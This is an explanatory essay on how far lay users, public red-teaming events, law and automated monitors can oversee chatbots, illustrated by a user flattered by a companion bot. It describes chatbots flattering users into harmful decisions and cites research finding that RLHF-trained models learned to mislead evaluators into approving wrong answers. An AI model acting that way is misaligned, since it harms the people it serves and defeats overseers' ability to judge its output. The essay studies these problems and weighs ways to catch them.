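A pause or a question in the middle of a chat would demand more of the user than a banner, which people can ignore. Before giving an opinion, the chatbot might ask Ruth what her sister would say about the plan, which would bring in the missing side of the argument when she needs it. Timing would be difficult, though. Half of the conversations in the logs had 14 messages or fewer, but some users exchanged tens of thousands of messages in total. A reminder that appeared only after an hour of continuous chat would miss someone who kept returning for short conversations about the same belief.

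Ruth could make better use of her foresight before she starts, while she still has doubts. She could agree with her sister or an accountant not to resign until one of them has seen the figures. That would give her some protection even if she later stopped noticing the flattery or began to enjoy it.

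## How much oversight can lay users provide?

Ruth's agreement with her sister or accountant would protect only Ruth. Other people who set up a supportive companion may be flattered in the same way, and they will be safer if someone who has already experienced this can get it fixed. Users can help by stopping or correcting their own conversations, reporting faults to the company, and taking part in organised tests.

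To stop a harmful conversation, Ruth has to notice the fault as it happens and want to leave. She also needs controls that work, such as a system prompt she can edit and a way to start again without the chatbot's memory of earlier chats, but she doesn't have to prove anything to anyone. Her correction usually helps only her, unless she has shared the chatbot. On a service like Character.AI, strangers can talk to a character that one person designed, so a careless system prompt can harm many people, and improving it can protect them.

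Ruth can report the flattery weeks later, so her report can help others even if she noticed it too late to protect herself. But the chatbot's remark about her sister would look like ordinary sympathy to a reviewer who saw only that reply. To understand what went wrong, the reviewer would also need the earlier turns, the system prompt and Ruth's explanation that her sister had a sensible worry about money.

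Reports also distort how common different faults appear, because people report only what they notice. Suppose 1,000 conversations contain harmful flattery and 100 contain insults. If users notice a tenth of the flattery and nine-tenths of the insults, and one in ten of those who notice sends a report, the company will receive ten reports of flattery and nine of insults. Flattery will look about as common as insults, although it is ten times as common.

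Testers can look for faults, repeat a question with different wording, and stay detached because nothing in the conversation is personal. But they need time, access to the chatbot and a clear idea of what counts as a failure.

### What users find

Some users test systems without anyone organising them. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) named this practice and described several real cases. It argues that ordinary users can find harmful behaviour that organised audits miss, whatever they know about the underlying algorithm. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) says that users in those cases came together on their own to suggest and test possible biases. Users found something in all of these cases, so the cases can't show how many faults went unnoticed.

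In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the quality of users' findings more closely. They asked 45 university students to look for harmful biases in Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written descriptions. After a ten-minute introduction, the students worked alone for 40 minutes with a tool that could show the images from two descriptions side by side. They submitted 164 reports, trying about five sets of descriptions for each.

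Comparing pictures helped users notice problems. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until they looked at the pictures of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. About three-quarters of the reports compared different descriptions. The same approach could expose a flattering chatbot, but two nine-turn conversations take longer to compare than two sets of pictures, and they may diverge for reasons unrelated to flattery.

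Personal knowledge helped too. In an earlier stage of the research, 11 people aged 18 to 80 tried a similar task, and several found more when they tested places, jobs or hobbies they knew well. Most didn't think to draw on their own lives until the researchers told them to. Users may know things that specialists don't, but they need some guidance to use that knowledge.

Deng and colleagues had 84 other people check the students' reports. On average, about 80 per cent of checkers understood why the student had found the pictures harmful. This is a weak test, because people can understand a complaint without agreeing with it. Dozens of reports were still hard to interpret, perhaps because the form didn't ask who would use the pictures or why. In a few cases the researchers understood a report but most checkers did not, possibly because few checkers belonged to the same minority group as the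 student. A company that kept only the reports most checkers understood would therefore lose some of the findings that make it worth asking users.

The students also covered some subjects much more thoroughly than others, with race and gender making up 69 per cent of the labels they gave for affected groups. Students who looked at more worked examples reported harms at a higher rate, but they often submitted close variations on those examples. Some of the ten industry practitioners who reviewed the results wanted to prioritise reports that had surprised other users, which would give reports of flattery low priority because flattery rarely surprises people.

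Four months later, 15 of the 17 students who answered a follow-up survey said the session had changed their awareness of how AI can cause harm, and about half had since looked for biases in daily life. These are self-reports from a minority of the group, and students who enjoyed the session were probably more likely to reply.

### Public testing events

Public events can recruit many more testers. In 2023, about 2,200 people at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, took part in red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. They attacked eight models in 21 challenges, according to Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024). The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, report 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions, of which the organisers accepted 2,702 (42 per cent, although the slides print 45). A company inviting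 reports from millions of users would therefore need an efficient way to sort the valid ones from the rest.

Contestants had most success with factual errors. ITPro Today reports that 76 per cent of submitted attempts to produce faulty maths succeeded, as did 61 per cent for false geography and 45 per cent for false legal information. Contestants found it rather hard to make the chatbots break their own rules. Those models are now old, but the contest shows that this format suits faults that appear quickly and can be checked against a clear answer. Conversations averaged 9.4 messages, which left little time for a chatbot's behaviour to drift slowly.

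Later events required more than a single bad reply. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which 495 hackers tested OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. To earn a cash reward, they had to show that the developer needed to tell the public more about the model's purpose, abilities or hazards. Representatives of OLMo's own safety programme decided whether they had done so. These judges knew the model well, but they had a conflict of interest because the complaints were about their own organisation's product. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, also noted that the 2024 DEF CON event was more methodical and less focused on one-off prompts than the previous one.

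A US exercise with the National Institute of Standards and Technology was open to any adult resident, not just hackers, and 457 people enrolled. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that participants tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, errors from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film guide. The organisers then recruited from the 30 highest scorers for a more demanding event on office software. Open enrolment can find talented amateurs whom a company would not have thought to hire. Kennedy and colleagues argue that companies' own testers are often too similar to one another and rely too much on developers' definitions of harm. But they don't report how many faults participants found, so it is unclear from the paper how much the public added.

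In 2024, the Singapore government agency IMDA ran an exercise in which specialists in culture, languages and AI from nine Asian countries tested four models for stereotypes about social groups in their own countries. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* reports that they produced over 1,000 successful prompts before the exercise opened to the public online. Someone can therefore be a lay user of AI but an expert on the harm in question. A nurse or a debt adviser might similarly recognise dangerous advice that a machine-learning engineer would miss.

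*Reality Check* (2025) suggests dividing the work between specialists, who can simulate sophisticated attacks and find deep-seated weaknesses, and members of the public, who can reveal everyday failures and unexpected uses. This is plausible, but none of these exercises compared the two groups' findings on the same chatbot.

AI can help testers search for faults, but testers may defer to its judgement. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people tested shopping chatbots with and without AI assistance. One AI tool suggested things to try, another pointed out possible failures, and a third drafted the report. With this help, the average success rate of people's attempts rose from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent, and they explored a wider range of attacks. However, the suggestions sometimes narrowed what they tried next, and they often accepted the AI's verdicts and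 drafts with few changes. A company may then believe that a person has judged a fault when that person has mostly approved an AI's judgement.

### When users' approval makes things worse

Rating replies is another form of oversight, and it requires very little of people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people judge a model's replies and developers train the model to produce replies that people would approve of. If the people judging can't tell a good reply from a bad one, the training can reward whichever replies persuade them.

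*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that models trained in this way learned to persuade evaluators to approve incorrect output. To test whether the imperfect reward was responsible, the researchers also trained models that were rewarded only for a correct answer to a question or a program that passed every test. These models became more accurate, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the questions, evaluators often said they were unsure because the explanations were generally unconvincing.

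This research used questions and programs with known answers. Companion chatbots are a harder case because there is no answer key to replace users' approval, and Cheng and colleagues found that people rate sycophantic replies more highly. If Ruth gives a thumbs-up to the reply about her sister, and the company trains on such ratings, the next user's chatbot could become slightly more flattering.

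A report that names a fault and includes the conversation is safer to learn from than a rating, because someone else can check it. But if a company trained a model only to reduce the number of reports, the model's faults might become harder to notice.

### What the law expects of overseers

The European Union's AI Act sets out what a human overseer should be able to do, but only for high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants. Under European Commission's *Article 14*, the text of the law as amended in July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be in a position to:

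- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore or reverse its output, or stop the system altogether

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in one annex to the law and 2 August 2028 for those covered by another annex, on regulated products.

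Article 4, on AI literacy, applies more widely because it covers ordinary chatbots as well as high-risk systems. It used to require organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that organisations now need only take measures to support the development of that literacy, and don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. *AI literacy*, published by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the duty covers an organisation's staff and others who use AI on its behalf, such as contractors.

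Neither article gives Ruth a duty to supervise her companion. The law places obligations on deployers, meaning those who use an AI system under their own authority, but it excludes people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Article 4 also doesn't require the company to teach her about flattery, because she isn't acting on its behalf. Her companion would generally not count as high-risk.

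If she opened the bakery and used a chatbot to answer customers, she would have to support her staff's AI literacy. If she used AI to select job applicants, she would also have to assign a competent person to oversee it. The law therefore sets the strictest requirements for oversight at work, where an employer can train the overseers, and none for people who chat with a bot privately.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act does give private users some protection that doesn't depend on their vigilance. It bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to. It also bans systems that distort behaviour in such ways by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. But a chatbot that flatters people as a side effect of its training may not be using a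 purposefully manipulative technique, and harm like Ruth's would be hard to prove.

### Can a duty to oversee do harm?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green reviewed 41 policies and found two connected flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't supervise algorithms as the policies expect. Second, the promise of supervision makes faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable, so governments adopt them without dealing with their basic problems. The person assigned to check the algorithm may then take the blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

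Green wants institutions to be responsible instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could review the case before the agency used the algorithm.

The argument is about governments, whose decisions people often can't escape, whereas Ruth chose her companion and can delete it. But that choice makes it easier to hold her responsible. A company could point to a warning label, a report button and a chart of internal scores, and argue that users who came to harm had ignored the safeguards. The evidence on warnings and displays gives little support for that claim. Under Green's standard, the company would have to show that people with these tools suffer less harm.

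There are still good reasons to keep people involved. Park, Barreto and colleagues point out that whether a reply is harmful depends on who asked and what they will do with the answer. Only Ruth knows whether she has savings, and her sister may know that Ruth has made impulsive decisions before. People also have a right to control their own conversations, even if they don't always use that control well. Green objects to treating the stop button as proof that the system is safe, which is compatible with keeping the button.

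### Automated monitors

Software can check every turn of every conversation, including those in which a happy user would never complain. Some monitors analyse only the text, while others use the model's activations. Newer tools can describe activations in words, so, unlike the MIT displays, they aren't limited to a fixed list of traits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents one such tool for the company's Claude models.

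In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that translating activations into text was proving workable, and that the company now builds monitors for its products on such tools. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough as a primary line of defence. Because the team has unusually good access to a model's activations, its assessment suggests that providers can't simply replace human oversight with monitoring.

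When harms are rare, even a fairly accurate monitor would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks a million conversations, of which 1,000 are seriously harmful. It catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. That produces 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about one in twelve is genuine. Someone still has to decide which. Reports from users or relatives could help by adding facts that aren't in the transcript.

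A monitor also finds only what it was designed to detect or what the underlying AI can recognise. Park, Barreto and colleagues note that automated testers can overlook harms specific to one field, as well as problems that the models they test also fail to recognise. Companies control their own monitors, so the public learns about a fault only if the company discloses it or an outsider finds it.

### Who should do which job

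The evidence suggests giving each job to whoever has the information and power to do it:

| Job | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ending or redirecting a conversation | the user | may not notice the fault, or may enjoy it |
| Explaining why a reply was harmful in context | users, relatives, people with relevant professional or cultural knowledge | reports may be unclear, and pleasant faults go unreported |
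| Watching all conversations for known faults | the provider, with automated monitors | false alarms and shared blind spots |
| Searching for new faults | outside testers, including lay people with AI help | coverage depends on who takes part and what organisers ask for |
| Deciding whether a reported fault is real | trained reviewers who are independent of the provider | slow and expensive |
| Fixing the model | the provider | may lose popularity or revenue by doing so |
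| Checking that the fix worked | outside testers | need access and a way to repeat the original test |

Lay users are best suited to contributing facts about their own lives, and least suited to watching constantly for a fault that pleases them. Providers could make it easier for users to contribute by improving the report form. With the user's consent, it could automatically attach the conversation, system prompt and model version. It could also include questions about what the user was trying to do, what the chatbot left out and what happened afterwards. Relatives should be able to submit reports too, since they may recognise a problem that the user can't see.

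Organised testers deserve to be paid for more than the faults they find. Some students in *WeAudit* submitted few reports but spent a long time exploring, and practitioners found several of those reports especially valuable. Paying only for successful reports would encourage people to look for quick, obvious failures. A tester looking for the kind of flattery Ruth met has to be willing to go through nine ordinary-looking turns of conversation and often find nothing.
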